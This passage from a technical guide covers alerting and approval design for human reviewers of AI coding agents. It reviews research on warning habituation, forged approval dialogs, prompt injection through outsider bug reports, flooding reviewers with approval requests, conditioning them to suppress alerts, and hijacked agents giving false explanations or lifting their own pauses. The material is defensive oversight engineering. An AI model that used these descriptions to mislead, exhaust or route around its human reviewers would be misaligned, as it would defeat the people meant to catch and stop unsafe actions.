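The interruption helped most when checking was easy. Compared with the disclaimer, it raised the share of participants who noticed something from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters, and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search with invented citations. The gains were much smaller for trip planning (7.9% to 15%) and email (9.3% to 15%). A participant can spot a German word in an English letter at a glance, but has to look up fares to find that one is $10 too high. Only about 20 people did each task with the interruption, so 15% is three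 people. The pattern is still a reason to put the evidence in the alert, since an interrupted reviewer may not look for it.

Technical experts did slightly worse than other participants with every warning. Li and colleagues suggest that experts focus on the quality of the agent's output and trust the process that produced it. The gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but nothing in the results suggests that expertise protected anyone. The example team shouldn't assume that its lead will notice an attack just because the lead is a good programmer.

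Warnings sometimes made people trust the agent more. Participants who missed the attack often reported increased trust, especially if they had seen the reminder or the interruption. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them. In the interruption group, those who missed the attack rated the experience 4.59 out of 5 for pleasantness, compared with 3.96 among those who noticed it. A team that chose alerts by asking reviewers which they liked could easily end up with ones that reassured people who had missed something.

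### What browser warnings achieved

People took browser warnings much more seriously. Akhawe and Felt counted 25,405,944 warnings in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013, from users who had agreed to share statistics. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious and phishing sites and about a quarter of Chrome's. For certificate warnings, which mean the browser can't confirm a website's identity, the rates were 33% in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

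The warnings about malicious sites were almost always right, and people only had to leave the page to heed them. In the agent study, participants had to work out what was wrong. Certificate warnings were less credible, because a badly configured website triggers the same warning as an attack. People will probably respond to a guard's alerts more as they did to malicious-site warnings if the alerts are usually right and offer a safe response that takes one click.

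Akhawe and Felt cite a laboratory study in which more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to ignore a warning, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. The participants in the "Are You Sure?" study also had nothing of their own to lose, so people protecting their own systems may do better.

Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014), then tested whether visual design explained the gap between the two browsers' certificate warnings. They randomly showed Chrome users one of seven versions and recorded 130,754 warnings over ten days:

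| Version shown in Chrome | Users who continued |
|---|---:|
| Chrome's own warning | 67.9% |
| The same with a policeman | 68.9% |
| The same with a criminal | 66.5% |
| The same with a red traffic light | 68.8% |
| Copy of Firefox's warning | 56.1% |
| The copy without its human figure | 55.9% |
| The copy in Google's colours and style | 55.8% |

Pictures and styling made almost no difference, but showing Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning cut the click-through rate by 12 percentage points. Felt and colleagues credit the warning's wording, layout or default button, though they didn't test these separately. The warning avoided jargon, explained what to do and made the safe choice clear. The real Firefox also had an extra dialog, which might have accounted for another 8 points. Design therefore explains between a third and a half of the 37-point gap between the browsers. Repetition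 may explain some of the rest, because Firefox remembered a user's decision about a site by default, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit.

### Habituation and varied warnings

Habituation is the decline in a person's response to a message they see repeatedly. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues observed it in two experiments in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). In the first, 15 people spent about half an hour a day in a brain scanner for five days, looking at 260 images each day, most of them security warnings. Activity in the visual areas of the brain fell each time a warning reappeared. Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and about 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to prevent the decline over the week.

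The second experiment tested whether people also stop obeying warnings. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students each installed and rated three phone apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The students had instructions to refuse any app with one of four permissions, such as "Delete your photos", and had passed a quiz on those four. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and about a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission.

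At the start, students refused 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%. For the other students, the store changed the warning's appearance each time, using 16 versions with different colours, symbols or animations, and they still refused 76%.

In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning reduced the odds of a correct refusal by about 2.7% if the warnings looked the same and 1.2% if they varied. The odds therefore halved after about 26 identical warnings or 58 varied ones. The example lead gets 17 alerts a day from the selective guard and would reach 26 on the second day. The odds could fall at quite a different rate for a professional reading detailed alerts, but keeping the number of daily alerts small doesn't prevent habituation. A rest may help, since the odds of a correct refusal roughly doubled after a day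 or more without warnings, though this estimate is very uncertain.

Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so some may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter. Vance and colleagues point out that this was true of both groups, so it can't easily explain the benefit of variation. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) describes a 2019 replication by Busse and colleagues of an earlier habituation experiment, with money added as an incentive. But the three-week benefit of varied warnings comes from one sample of students, and such warnings have had little practical use. *APOLLO* (2024), a paper on phishing warnings, reports that no browser or email program is known to vary them.

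Reviewers can miss new content in an alert that looks the same as earlier ones. In a 2013 experiment that Vance and colleagues summarise, participants saw the same dialog many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its message changed. An approval prompt has the same weakness if its layout stays the same while the command changes from reading a file to deleting one. People who get used to ignoring warnings in one setting may also ignore similar ones elsewhere, according to *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023). The team's serious alerts should therefore look different from its agent's ordinary approval prompts.

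Something similar may happen when people review code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people who had each done at least ten. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments per review fell by 22%. The median time before a review rose from about 4 hours to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute to a growing backlog rather than closer reading.

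The agents also received updates during the seven months, and better code would deserve more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues found that approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient, but the agents' code could still have improved. A reviewer's experience predicted approval much more strongly than the date did, which is a better argument against that explanation. But nobody measured how many defects the reviewers missed, so the study can't show whether the extra approvals were mistakes. Planted tests could measure missed defects directly.

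Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and giving some of a reviewer's work to a second person after a long run of approvals. Rotation would also give each reviewer the kind of break that seemed to help the students. But it could take decisions away from the person who knows the system best.

### Making approval take effort

Designers sometimes require an extra step before a person can approve an action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls this strategic friction. The person might have to wait ten seconds, type the name of the database they are about to delete, or choose between alternatives instead of accepting a single recommendation. The aim is to stop the person from responding automatically and give them time to think.

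An extra click does little to stop people from continuing past a warning. In the Chrome experiment, 98% of users who took the first step past the copy of Firefox's warning also took the second. Firefox itself had a third step, a separate dialog with technical details, and 15% of users stopped there. Many certificate warnings came from badly configured websites, so some of those users were probably avoiding a harmless site. For malicious and phishing sites, Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one, yet more Chrome users continued. The number of clicks is therefore a poor measure of how much a warning makes people think.

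Some evidence supports forced delays. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reviews research in which well-framed delays helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice and rely less on AI. It also reports that people kept skimming when there was too little friction and found too much of it burdensome. A delay gives the reviewer no new information, so it helps mainly when they already have what they need and are about to click too quickly. If the evidence is in a log they haven't opened, they can wait out a ten-second delay without reading it.

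Typing the name of a database makes reviewers look at it, which could stop them from deleting the live database instead of a test copy. It wouldn't help if they meant to delete that database but didn't know that a colleague still needed the data. People can also copy and paste the name after a few repetitions. It is better to require the check that matters. For the debug.log alert, the "Allow" button could stay disabled until the lead had searched the log for the token. Even then, the lead could misread the result, as participants in *Looks Fine to Me* sometimes misread the evidence from their own checks.

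Some products require a person to do more than click a button. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes a "watch mode" in OpenAI's Operator agent, which requires a person to actively supervise the agent on sensitive sites such as email. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control to a person who changes the details of an action before it runs. Watch mode takes the person's full attention, so it suits a short, risky task better than an overnight run.

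A rough calculation shows when an extra step is worthwhile. Suppose the step lets the reviewer stop another 15% of unsafe actions. For the database deletion, with a 1% chance of losing 100 hours of work, it saves 0.01 × 0.15 × 100 hours, or 9 minutes, on average, so even a two-minute check is worthwhile. For an ordinary command with a 1 in 1,000 chance of wasting an hour, the same step saves about half a second. A ten-second delay there would take roughly twenty times as long as it saved, and it could also cause habituation.

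If approval takes too much effort, people bypass it. Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval played a part in 80 of their 290 reports. Some users had turned on "YOLO mode", which allows every action without asking, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Adding ten seconds to each of 300 prompts would take 50 minutes, giving even careful users a reason to turn the prompts off. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed and surveyed also described giving up on reading the information in prompts because of time pressure, fatigue or overload.

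Only the risky choice should require extra effort. The lead should be able to stop the agent or cancel a leaked token with one click.

### Rules for choosing a form

The evidence against one-time disclaimers is strong, but the rules on reminders and required effort depend more on judgement.

1. **Use a passive label when a glance is enough.** The reviewer should already be making the decision that the label concerns, as with the band that marks the live database. A general disclaimer about AI risks does not meet this test.
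2. **Use a persistent reminder for a condition that continues.** "The guard has returned no verdicts since 02:40" is a good example. Remove it when the guard recovers, so that people don't learn to see it as decoration. Avoid a permanent badge that says protection is on, because it may reassure people who should be checking.
3. **Interrupt when a person must act soon and can act.** A possible token leak justifies a phone call at night. If the first person doesn't answer within a few minutes, call someone else and keep the action blocked in the meantime.
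4. **If the check takes more than a minute or two, don't hold the reviewer in a dialog.** Keep the action blocked and put the case in a queue, with the evidence attached. Someone who wants to get back to work may otherwise guess.
5. **Require effort only to approve serious, permanent actions.** Make the effort a check of the fact that matters. Number matching, in which the person enters a number shown on another screen, has a different main purpose, which is to confirm that they are approving the right request.
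6. **Vary the appearance of serious alerts that recur.** Change the colour, symbol or heading, but keep the facts and responses in the same order so that the reviewer can find them quickly. Variation can make a forged alert harder to recognise, so the team also needs a reliable way to confirm where an alert came from.

Changing the form of an alert won't help if the guard sends too many false ones. When people keep ignoring an alert, the team can compare when it was sent, opened and acted on. A long delay before opening suggests that people aren't noticing the alert, so a phone call might help. If people open it promptly but do nothing, the team should ask whether they understood it, believed it and had permission to act.

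## Protecting alerts from forgery and flooding

An attacker who hijacks an agent also has a reason to mislead the reviewer, because the reviewer can stop the attack. In the example pipeline, an outsider can influence much of an alert just by filing a bug report:

| Part of the alert | Who can influence it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | The agent, and anyone whose text it has read | The team lead approves a false description |
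| Quoted content | The outsider who wrote the bug report | The lead mistakes the quotation for part of the alert |
| Severity label | Whoever sets the rules, and the outsider if the guard scores the report's wording | A serious alert goes into the weekly summary |
| Log | Any program with permission to write to it, perhaps including the agent | The evidence is false or missing |
| Queue | Anyone who can trigger alerts or silence them | A real alert gets buried or never arrives |

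OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes lists of common software risks, calls this kind of problem human-agent trust exploitation and puts it ninth on its 2026 list for AI agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes it as confident, polished explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* also uses the term for tricking people into giving away sensitive information.

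*AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, describes a similar category, human-in-the-loop traps, in which online content takes over an agent to influence its supervisor. The researchers expect such traps to wear reviewers down with requests or show them technical summaries that a non-expert would probably approve. The evidence is still thin. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* quotes Franklin as saying that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, but the paper describes attacks on supervisors as largely unexplored.

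The evidence about approval prompts is firmer. Researchers have forged approval dialogs in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs*. Anthropic classed the reports as informational, and Microsoft closed the report it received without a fix, saying the behaviour didn't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. Teams that rely on a tool's built-in prompts should therefore check for themselves where the prompt text comes from.

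### Take the facts from a trusted recorder

An agent's summary can be wrong even if the agent is not trying to deceive anyone. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) shows an approval prompt in which an agent, misled about who made a suggestion, repeated the attacker's false claim to a user who trusted the agent.

A trusted recorder avoids this by reading the facts from the action itself. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built one for web-browsing agents. Before the agent submits a form, the software reads the real destination, recipient and amount from the form and ignores the button's label and the agent's description. It flags any outside recipient or amount that the user's instruction didn't mention. The approval prompt appears in the browser's own interface, where a web page can't alter it, and refusing is the default.

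The researchers tested this on 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks with five models. Attacks succeeded in 78% of trials with no approval prompt, 72% with a prompt based on the page's own labels, and 0% with the card. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without any prompt.

However, the "user" in these tests was a program that refused every action the card flagged. The 0% shows that the card exposed the attacks, but not that people would have refused them. The program also followed a different rule for the ordinary prompt, where it refused only if the label named an alarming action that the task hadn't called for.

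Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested prompts that show both the recorded facts and the agent's explanation. They replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack, with an agent that described its actions falsely. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when a simulated approver saw only the agent's description, and 3% when it compared the recorded facts with the task. But when the approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was shown, attacks succeeded 54% of the time even with the recorded facts beside it. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%.

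This is a reason to change the rewritten alert about debug.log, which shows the agent's explanation with the label "unchecked". A label doesn't help a reviewer who believes the explanation anyway. Kodathala and colleagues keep the explanation collapsed, which is safer, and a reviewer who needs it to understand the task can open it with one click.

The recorder should also sign each alert so that the alert system can detect changes made in transit. Teams may have to add this themselves, since messages in A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, currently have no fields for checking integrity. But a signature can't correct a bad record. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of instructions passed between AI agents, found that signing protected messages from tampering, but its overall benefit was limited by how faithfully the system had captured the requirements beforehand. If the recorder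 logs only a script's name and misses the file that the script posts, the signed alert will still lack the information the lead needs.

The main drawback is the engineering work required. The recorder has to sit between the agent and every tool with outside effects, and it needs an up-to-date description of each tool's inputs. The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built has about 5,600 lines of code and requires approval for every use of a tool it has no description for. But it handles a typical request in only 3.5 milliseconds, not counting network time or the reviewer's time.

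### Keep outside text apart from the alert

The lead still needs to see some outside text, such as the bug report's request for "a full log with settings". The alert system should escape this text, meaning that it displays special characters as plain text and doesn't treat them as formatting or commands. In the example pipeline, the system could follow these rules:

- The heading, field names and buttons come from a fixed template.
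- Quotations appear in their own box, with the writer's name and a label such as "outside user".
- Links and formatting in a quotation don't work.
- The system marks invisible characters and shows how much text it has cut from a long quotation.
- Different actions never produce identical prompts.

Some tools already have partial protections. Kodathala and colleagues found that OpenClaw, an open agent program, escapes invisible characters, limits the length of its approval prompts and masks any secrets in them. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting agents to tools. By contrast with OpenClaw, the form feature in one software kit for the protocol passed on whatever text a server supplied, and two payments of very different sizes produced identical requests. The standard already tells developers to use another method for sensitive requests, so the problem is partly how people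 use it.

If the guard is a model that reads outside text, that text can also affect the severity label. Fixed rules based on the recorded action can set a minimum severity. For example, any attempt to send an access token outside the company should get the highest severity, even if a bug report makes it sound harmless.

The lead's reply needs protection as well, because if the lead can approve an action by typing "yes" in the agent's chat, so can anyone else who can write there. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case from an earlier security exercise in which an agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset. Both replies came from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the owner. The team should accept decisions only on a page that requires the lead to log in and that the agent can't reach.

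Forged alerts are easier to recognise if the message to the lead's phone is only a notice that a case is waiting, and the lead opens the alert page from a bookmark. Any message containing an approval request or a link to a login page is then suspicious, however genuine it looks.

It is less clear whether approval needs a separate device. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, a trusted prompt on the agent's own computer did as well as one on a phone in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. But none of the simulated attackers controlled the computer's display, so the tests did not cover the case where a phone helps most. If the agent can run arbitrary commands on the lead's laptop, a separate device is worth the inconvenience.

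Escaping makes some legitimate text harder to read, including names in other alphabets and long error messages. Shortening a quotation may also hide the important part. The alert page should therefore offer the full text in a separate view, though the lead will sometimes need another minute to read it.

### Tie approval to the exact action

Suppose the lead searches debug.log, finds no token and allows the post. If the approval names only the file, the agent could change the file's contents before posting it. The approval should cover the contents that the lead checked and lapse if those contents change. European payment rules similarly require a payer's approval code to be linked to the amount and the payee, and the code becomes invalid if either changes.

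The gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues applies this to agents:

1. It stores the whole proposed action and calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any detail of the action changes.
2. It builds the approval prompt from the stored action.
3. The reviewer's phone signs the fingerprint together with a number that is valid only once.
4. The gateway runs the stored action and marks the approval as used. If the agent sends a changed version, the gateway refuses it.

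If the reviewer approved action *A*, the gateway will run a later request *A′* only if

fingerprint(*A′*) = fingerprint(*A*),

and only if the approval is unused and has not expired.

In simulations, attacks that changed or reused an action after approval always succeeded when the approval covered only the agent's session, but never succeeded with the gateway and a fairly attentive simulated approver. The researchers also proved that an action runs only if the reviewer approved that action, assuming that the reviewer decides from the recorded facts, only the reviewer can register the approving device, and the approval page accurately shows what is being approved. The first assumption fails if a busy reviewer approves an action without reading the facts.

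Many existing tools don't provide this protection. The same paper audited ten software frameworks for running agents and could measure the link between approval and execution in eight. Three tied the two together and one did so partly. In the other four, something could change the action between approval and execution. Five frameworks would also run an approved action twice if someone restored an earlier saved state. A team that knows about these problems can fix some of them by resuming paused work only through a trusted service.

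Even an unchanged command can do more than the reviewer expected. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested Claude Code on ordinary tasks with no attacker. In 9 of 20 runs, when the agent ran a command to save its changes, the project's automation added a file that the approval was not meant to cover. In 18 of 19 runs, a sub-agent that the main agent had started used an approval given to the main agent.

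Wang then designed a token that ties an approval to a particular person, agent, session, tool, set of inputs, scope and expiry time. When Wang replayed the recorded runs, the token stopped every case in which a sub-agent borrowed an approval. It also stopped approvals from carrying over to a later session, though the earlier session was simulated. But it prevented only one of the nine cases in which a save included an extra file, because in the others the command exactly matched the approved one. Wang designed the scenarios to expose these gaps, so the rates don't show how often the gaps occur in normal work.

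For a command with wide effects, the lead should therefore approve the result where possible. The agent can make its changes in a staging area, and the approval can cover a fingerprint of the staged files. If the project's automation adds another file, the fingerprint changes and the approval lapses. An email or a payment has no result to inspect until it is too late, so the software should check the recipient, amount and attachments again just before sending, as the browser card does for recipients and amounts.

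Requiring a new approval whenever a message changes creates more prompts. If the agent corrects a spelling mistake in an approved message, the lead has to review it again. Irshad and colleagues reduce these prompts by ignoring differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces in a recipient's address. A team can make similar exceptions, but each one lets an attacker change that detail without a new approval.

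Another way to reduce prompts is to let the reviewer approve similar actions in advance. Kodathala and colleagues limit each saved approval to one tool in one session, with an expiry time and a maximum number of uses, and never let the agent use it to choose a new recipient. Saved approvals can still be dangerous if the reviewer is careless. In an attack that tried to extend an approval to a new recipient, offering saved approvals lowered the attack's success rate from 20% to zero for a fairly attentive simulated approver, but raised it from 30% to 70% for a careless one, who had in effect approved all the later uses at once.

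### Make a missing alert detectable

If an approval prompt goes missing, the action stays blocked and somebody eventually notices that work has stopped. A missing alert is worse, because an empty queue looks the same whether nothing has happened or something has deleted the alerts.

The recorder can number its alerts so that gaps are visible. If the alert page receives numbers 41, 42 and 44, it can detect that 43 is missing and request another copy from the recorder. The recorder must assign the numbers before any other program can filter or delete an alert. If the agent assigned them, it could skip an alert and continue the sequence without a gap.

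Numbering alone can't show that the latest alert is missing, since there is no later number to compare it with. To catch this, the recorder could send a signed message every five minutes, such as "latest alert: 44", and a separate program could warn the lead if the messages stop or the numbers disagree. The program should run on another machine and reach the lead through another channel, or the same fault could stop both the alerts and the warnings.

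Waiting for more missed signals before sending a warning reduces false alarms but delays the response to real failures. A signal sent every five minutes is sent 288 times a day. If ordinary network faults lose one signal in a thousand, warning after every miss would produce a false alarm about every three and a half days. Warning only after two misses in a row would make false alarms very rare if the losses were independent, but real network faults often last several minutes, so one fault could cause both misses. The lead would also not learn of a real failure until five to ten minutes after it began.

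These signals show that messages are getting through, but not that the guard still detects danger or that the phone still rings. To check both, the team can send a harmless test event once a day through the entire route, from the guard to the on-call person's phone. This takes somebody a minute. The test should run during working hours and be clearly labelled, so that it doesn't become another false alarm at night.

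### AI triage systems that read attackers' text

An AI triage model, which investigates alerts and closes the harmless ones, needs the same protections as a human reviewer. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection, because the logs it reads contain bug reports, file names and web addresses written by outsiders. Franklin and colleagues list automated checkers among the targets of the traps they describe, and warn that harmless-sounding framing can get malicious instructions past them.

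Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 language models to approve or refuse 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the recorded facts. In one case, the agent's description left out one of an email's recipients. All 15 models approved the request based on that description but refused it when the recorded facts included the missing recipient.

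The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the recorded facts, compared with none when they saw the agent's description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholder text instead of realistic message content. Without them, the rate would be about 2%. The test covered approval requests, and triaging logs may be harder because a log can contain thousands of lines of outside text.

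Labelling that text helps but is not enough. Irshad and colleagues told their agents which text came from the web page, but they warn that attackers can evade such labels. In their tests, removing the labels did not change the final result, because fixed checks on the action still blocked every attack.

*Signed but Not Safe*, the study of messages between agents, also supports using fixed checks. It compared a language model with ordinary code as the final check on whether a decision met the requirements. The model cost as much to run as signed messages checked by code, but under attack the share of cases in which it let violations through was about 20 percentage points higher. For triage, this suggests using code for any condition the team can state exactly, such as whether a token left the company, and keeping the model for the rest.

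The team can apply the other requirements like this:

- The model gets no tools that can change anything, and it can only close an alert, escalate it or ask for more evidence.
- A decision to close applies only to the events the model saw. If the same agent does something new, the alert reopens.
- The model's opinion never counts as a person's approval. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, one of the designs tested by Kodathala and colleagues, enforces this rule.
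- A separate program counts the alerts. If 109 went in, the numbers closed, escalated and still waiting must add up to 109.

These limits make triage less useful. A model that sees only the recorded fields will sometimes lack the sentence that explains why an action was harmless, so it will escalate more alerts to the lead. An outsider may also be able to flood the reviewer by writing text that makes the model escalate everything.

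### Attempts to exhaust the reviewer

Attackers have already used floods of requests to get logins approved. Many companies send an approval request to an employee's phone whenever someone logs in with the employee's password. In September 2022, an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in. According to Uber, the contractor did not approve the requests at first but eventually accepted one, which let the attacker in.

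The following month, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommended number matching for organisations that used such requests and couldn't yet adopt a phishing-resistant login method. The number appears on the login screen, so an employee who didn't start the login can't see it and can't let an attacker in just by tapping a button to stop the requests.

Number matching is less effective for AI agents because the reviewer never starts the request. The alert page could show the number beside the evidence, so the reviewer would have to open the page before approving. This would prevent blind approval from a locked phone, but the reviewer could still copy the number without reading the evidence. The number also doesn't identify the action being approved, so it needs to be combined with the action's fingerprint.

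Agent frameworks offer little protection against floods of approval requests. None of the seven that Kodathala and colleagues could measure limited the number of requests during a run, and in five the agent could open 20 in a single turn. The researchers' own gateway merges identical requests, allows one open request per session and three per reviewer, and locks out an agent after three refusals. In simulations, these limits reduced the success rate of flooding from 100% to between 45% and 60%.

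A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the reviewer wrongly approves each malicious request with probability *q*, independently of the others. After *n* requests, the chance of at least one mistaken approval is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Chance of approving each malicious request | After 3 requests | After 20 requests |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 14% | 64% |
| 20% | 49% | 99% |
| 86% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

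The last row uses the rate at which Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. Limiting requests helps a careful reviewer a lot but does almost nothing for one who approves nearly everything. In a real flood, *q* would probably rise as the reviewer got tired, which makes an early limit more useful.

**Request limits by source.** The example team could allow two open alerts for each bug report and merge the rest into a count. Like grouping, limits work better by source than by agent. But an attacker can file many reports from new accounts, so unknown outsiders also need a shared limit, and some space in the queue should be kept for alerts from other sources. The gateway also adds up actions over ten minutes, so an agent can't avoid approval by splitting one large action into several small ones.

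Limits on alerts can make an honest user who files five urgent reports wait for hours, and an attacker can use up a limit that all new users share. Excess requests should stay blocked and be counted where reviewers can see them. If the system discarded them, an attacker could fill the limit with harmless requests and then act without an alert. Alerts at the top severity level should bypass the limits, although the system can still group repeats of the same event.

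The pipeline should pause an agent after a person refuses three of its requests. Three refusals are good evidence that the agent is hijacked or has misunderstood its task, and the pause keeps it from asking until somebody gives in. But an attacker can then halt useful work by getting the agent to make three bad requests.

If three refusals paused the entire example pipeline for an hour, the team would lose about 417 actions. A pause from eleven at night until seven in the morning would lose about 3,300, a third of the day's work. The team can reduce the loss by pausing only the work on the bug report involved. The affected agents can then start other tasks in new sessions, without the malicious text in their working memory. An attacker could still stop honest work on that report, but the loss would be much smaller. Somebody outside the pipeline must lift the pause, because a hijacked agent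 would lift its own.

**A surge in alerts should itself trigger an alert.** The selective guard sends 17 alerts a day, or about one every 85 minutes. If they arrived independently, three or more would fall within the same ten-minute period only about once a month, and five or more less than once a century. Real alerts come in clusters, so the team should set the threshold from its own records, though five in ten minutes would be a reasonable starting point.

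The surge alert should replace the individual messages with one that gives the total, the most serious case, any source they have in common, and the number of alerts still waiting. The lead can then investigate the surge, and may find that one bug report caused all of it. An attacker could also create a surge as a distraction, so serious alerts from unrelated sources need to reach the lead separately, and a second person should watch them if the surge lasts.

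### Attempts to teach reviewers that alerts are false

Instead of flooding the reviewer with alerts, a patient attacker can trigger the same harmless one every few days until the reviewer stops reading it, as habituation would predict, or writes a rule to suppress it. The attacker then carries out the real attack in a way that produces the same alert.

The team can look for deliberate flooding by counting false alarms by source as well as by type. Twenty false alarms from the company's own test suite probably mean that a rule needs correcting, but twenty from one outside account deserve an investigation, even if each was harmless. An attacker can spread the alerts over several accounts, so the team should also look for new accounts that all trigger the same rule. These checks take time and will flag some honest users who write unusual bug reports.

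Each suppression rule should state its owner, reason and expiry date, and the exact action, source and target it covers. A rule should never cover a whole category of alerts that an outsider can trigger. The system should keep counting the alerts each rule suppresses, and end the rule early if the count jumps or a blocked action succeeds. Neither the agent nor the triage model should be able to create or extend a rule.

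If suppression rules expire after 30 days, an attacker who tricks the team into suppressing an alert has at most a month to use the gap. A shorter period is safer but takes more work. If the team has 20 rules, about five will expire each week, and reviewing them at ten minutes each takes around 50 minutes. If the rules lasted only a week, the reviews would take more than three hours a week. The team could use short periods for rules that outsiders might exploit and longer ones for rules about its own tests.

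Before renewing a suppression rule, its owner should have to look at recent examples of the alerts it hid. If renewal takes a single click, the owner will probably renew every rule out of habit, and the expiry date will serve no purpose. If the owner has left the company or doesn't respond, the rule should lapse and the alerts should return. Some will be false alarms, but the team can see and correct those, whereas a forgotten rule could hide a real attack indefinitely.

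## Recording alerts and decisions for audit

After the team lead closes an alert, someone else may need to reconstruct what happened, perhaps months later and without the lead's help. The audit record stores the event, what the reviewer was shown, the reviewer's decision, and what ran afterward. Unlike an ordinary log of the agent's actions, it links those actions to a person's decision.

### What to record

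Suppose the lead answers the alert about debug.log, searches the file for the access token, finds nothing and allows the post. A full record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Alert 52. At 03:12 agent 3 tried to run "bash scripts/share-log.sh 4127", which attaches debug.log to a public bug report |
| Source | Bug report 4127, from an outside user. A test script read the settings file at 02:58 and then wrote debug.log |
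| Guard | Version 2.4, rules of November 3. Verdict: block, under "Nothing from the settings folder leaves the company". Score: 0.87 |
| What the reviewer saw | Saved copy of the alert page. The agent's explanation stayed collapsed |
| Delivery | Phone call at 03:13, answered at 03:16. Page open from 03:17 to 03:20 |
| Checks | Searched debug.log for the token at 03:19. No match |
| Decision | Team lead, logged in with a security key, allowed the post once at 03:20 |
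| Reason | "No token in the log, and the reporter needs it" |
| What ran | The same command at 03:20, with the same debug.log that the lead searched (matching fingerprints) |
| Effects | debug.log became public on report 4127. No other file changed |
| Missing | The text of agent 3's comment at 03:05 |

The recorder should save the alert page as the lead saw it. If an auditor rebuilds the page later from the data, a newer template may show something the lead never saw. The recorder should also save the guard's version, because guards change often and nobody can rerun the case on the same guard without it. It should keep the score of 0.87 too, even though it didn't help the lead. After a few hundred cases, the team can compare scores with outcomes and learn what that score means.

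The lead should give the reason before the action runs, because a reason written after a leak is likely to be a defence of the decision. Writing one sentence takes about 20 seconds, so 17 alerts a day take about six minutes. If the lead doesn't respond, the record should show that.

An auditor could use this record to answer some questions but not others:

| Question | Answer from the record |
|---|---|
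| Did the lead search the same file that went out? | Yes, the fingerprints match |
| Did the lead's check cover the whole rule? | No. The lead searched for the token, but the rule covers everything in the settings folder |
| Did the lead understand the alert? | Unknown. An open page doesn't show that anyone read it |
| Did the 03:05 comment leak the token? | Unknown. Someone has to read the comment on the bug report |
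| Why did the agent try to post the log? | Partly known. The bug report asked for it, but the agent's own explanation may be false |
| Has an outsider misused the log? | Unknown. The recorder covers only the pipeline |

The second answer shows a mistake that the lead missed. Other settings may now be public, and the auditor can check whether the team kept a copy of debug.log.

Actions that raise no alert need only a short entry, and storage is rarely an obstacle. At the typical sizes in Caper's tests, 10,000 actions a day would produce about 9 megabytes of short reports on each action's effects and about 625 megabytes of raw system activity. Six months of the raw activity would take roughly 114 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

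General logging standards cover part of this list. SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies that audit records should establish what happened, when and where, the source and outcome, and who or what was involved. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, has conventions for logging an agent's model calls and tool calls, but the text of prompts and tool results is optional because it may be sensitive. A team that only turns on standard logging could therefore have no record of the material the agent read or the page the reviewer saw.

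### Detecting changes to the log

An intruder, or an employee hiding a mistake, may try to edit the record afterwards. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It links the entries with hashes, the same kind of fingerprint that ties an approval to an exact action. The chain works like this:

1. The recorder writes the first entry and calculates its hash, *h₁*.
2. For every later entry, it calculates a hash of the new entry together with the previous hash: *hₙ* = H(*hₙ₋₁*, entry *n*).
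3. Every five minutes, it sends the latest hash to a second log on another machine, under a different administrator.
4. An auditor recalculates the chain from the stored entries and compares the results with the hashes in the second log.

If someone changes the lead's decision in entry 52 from "allow" to "refuse", the hash of that entry and every later hash will no longer match. A person who controls the log could recalculate them all in seconds, so the chain alone gives little protection against an insider. But that person can't change the hashes in the second log, so the auditor will find that the two logs differ.

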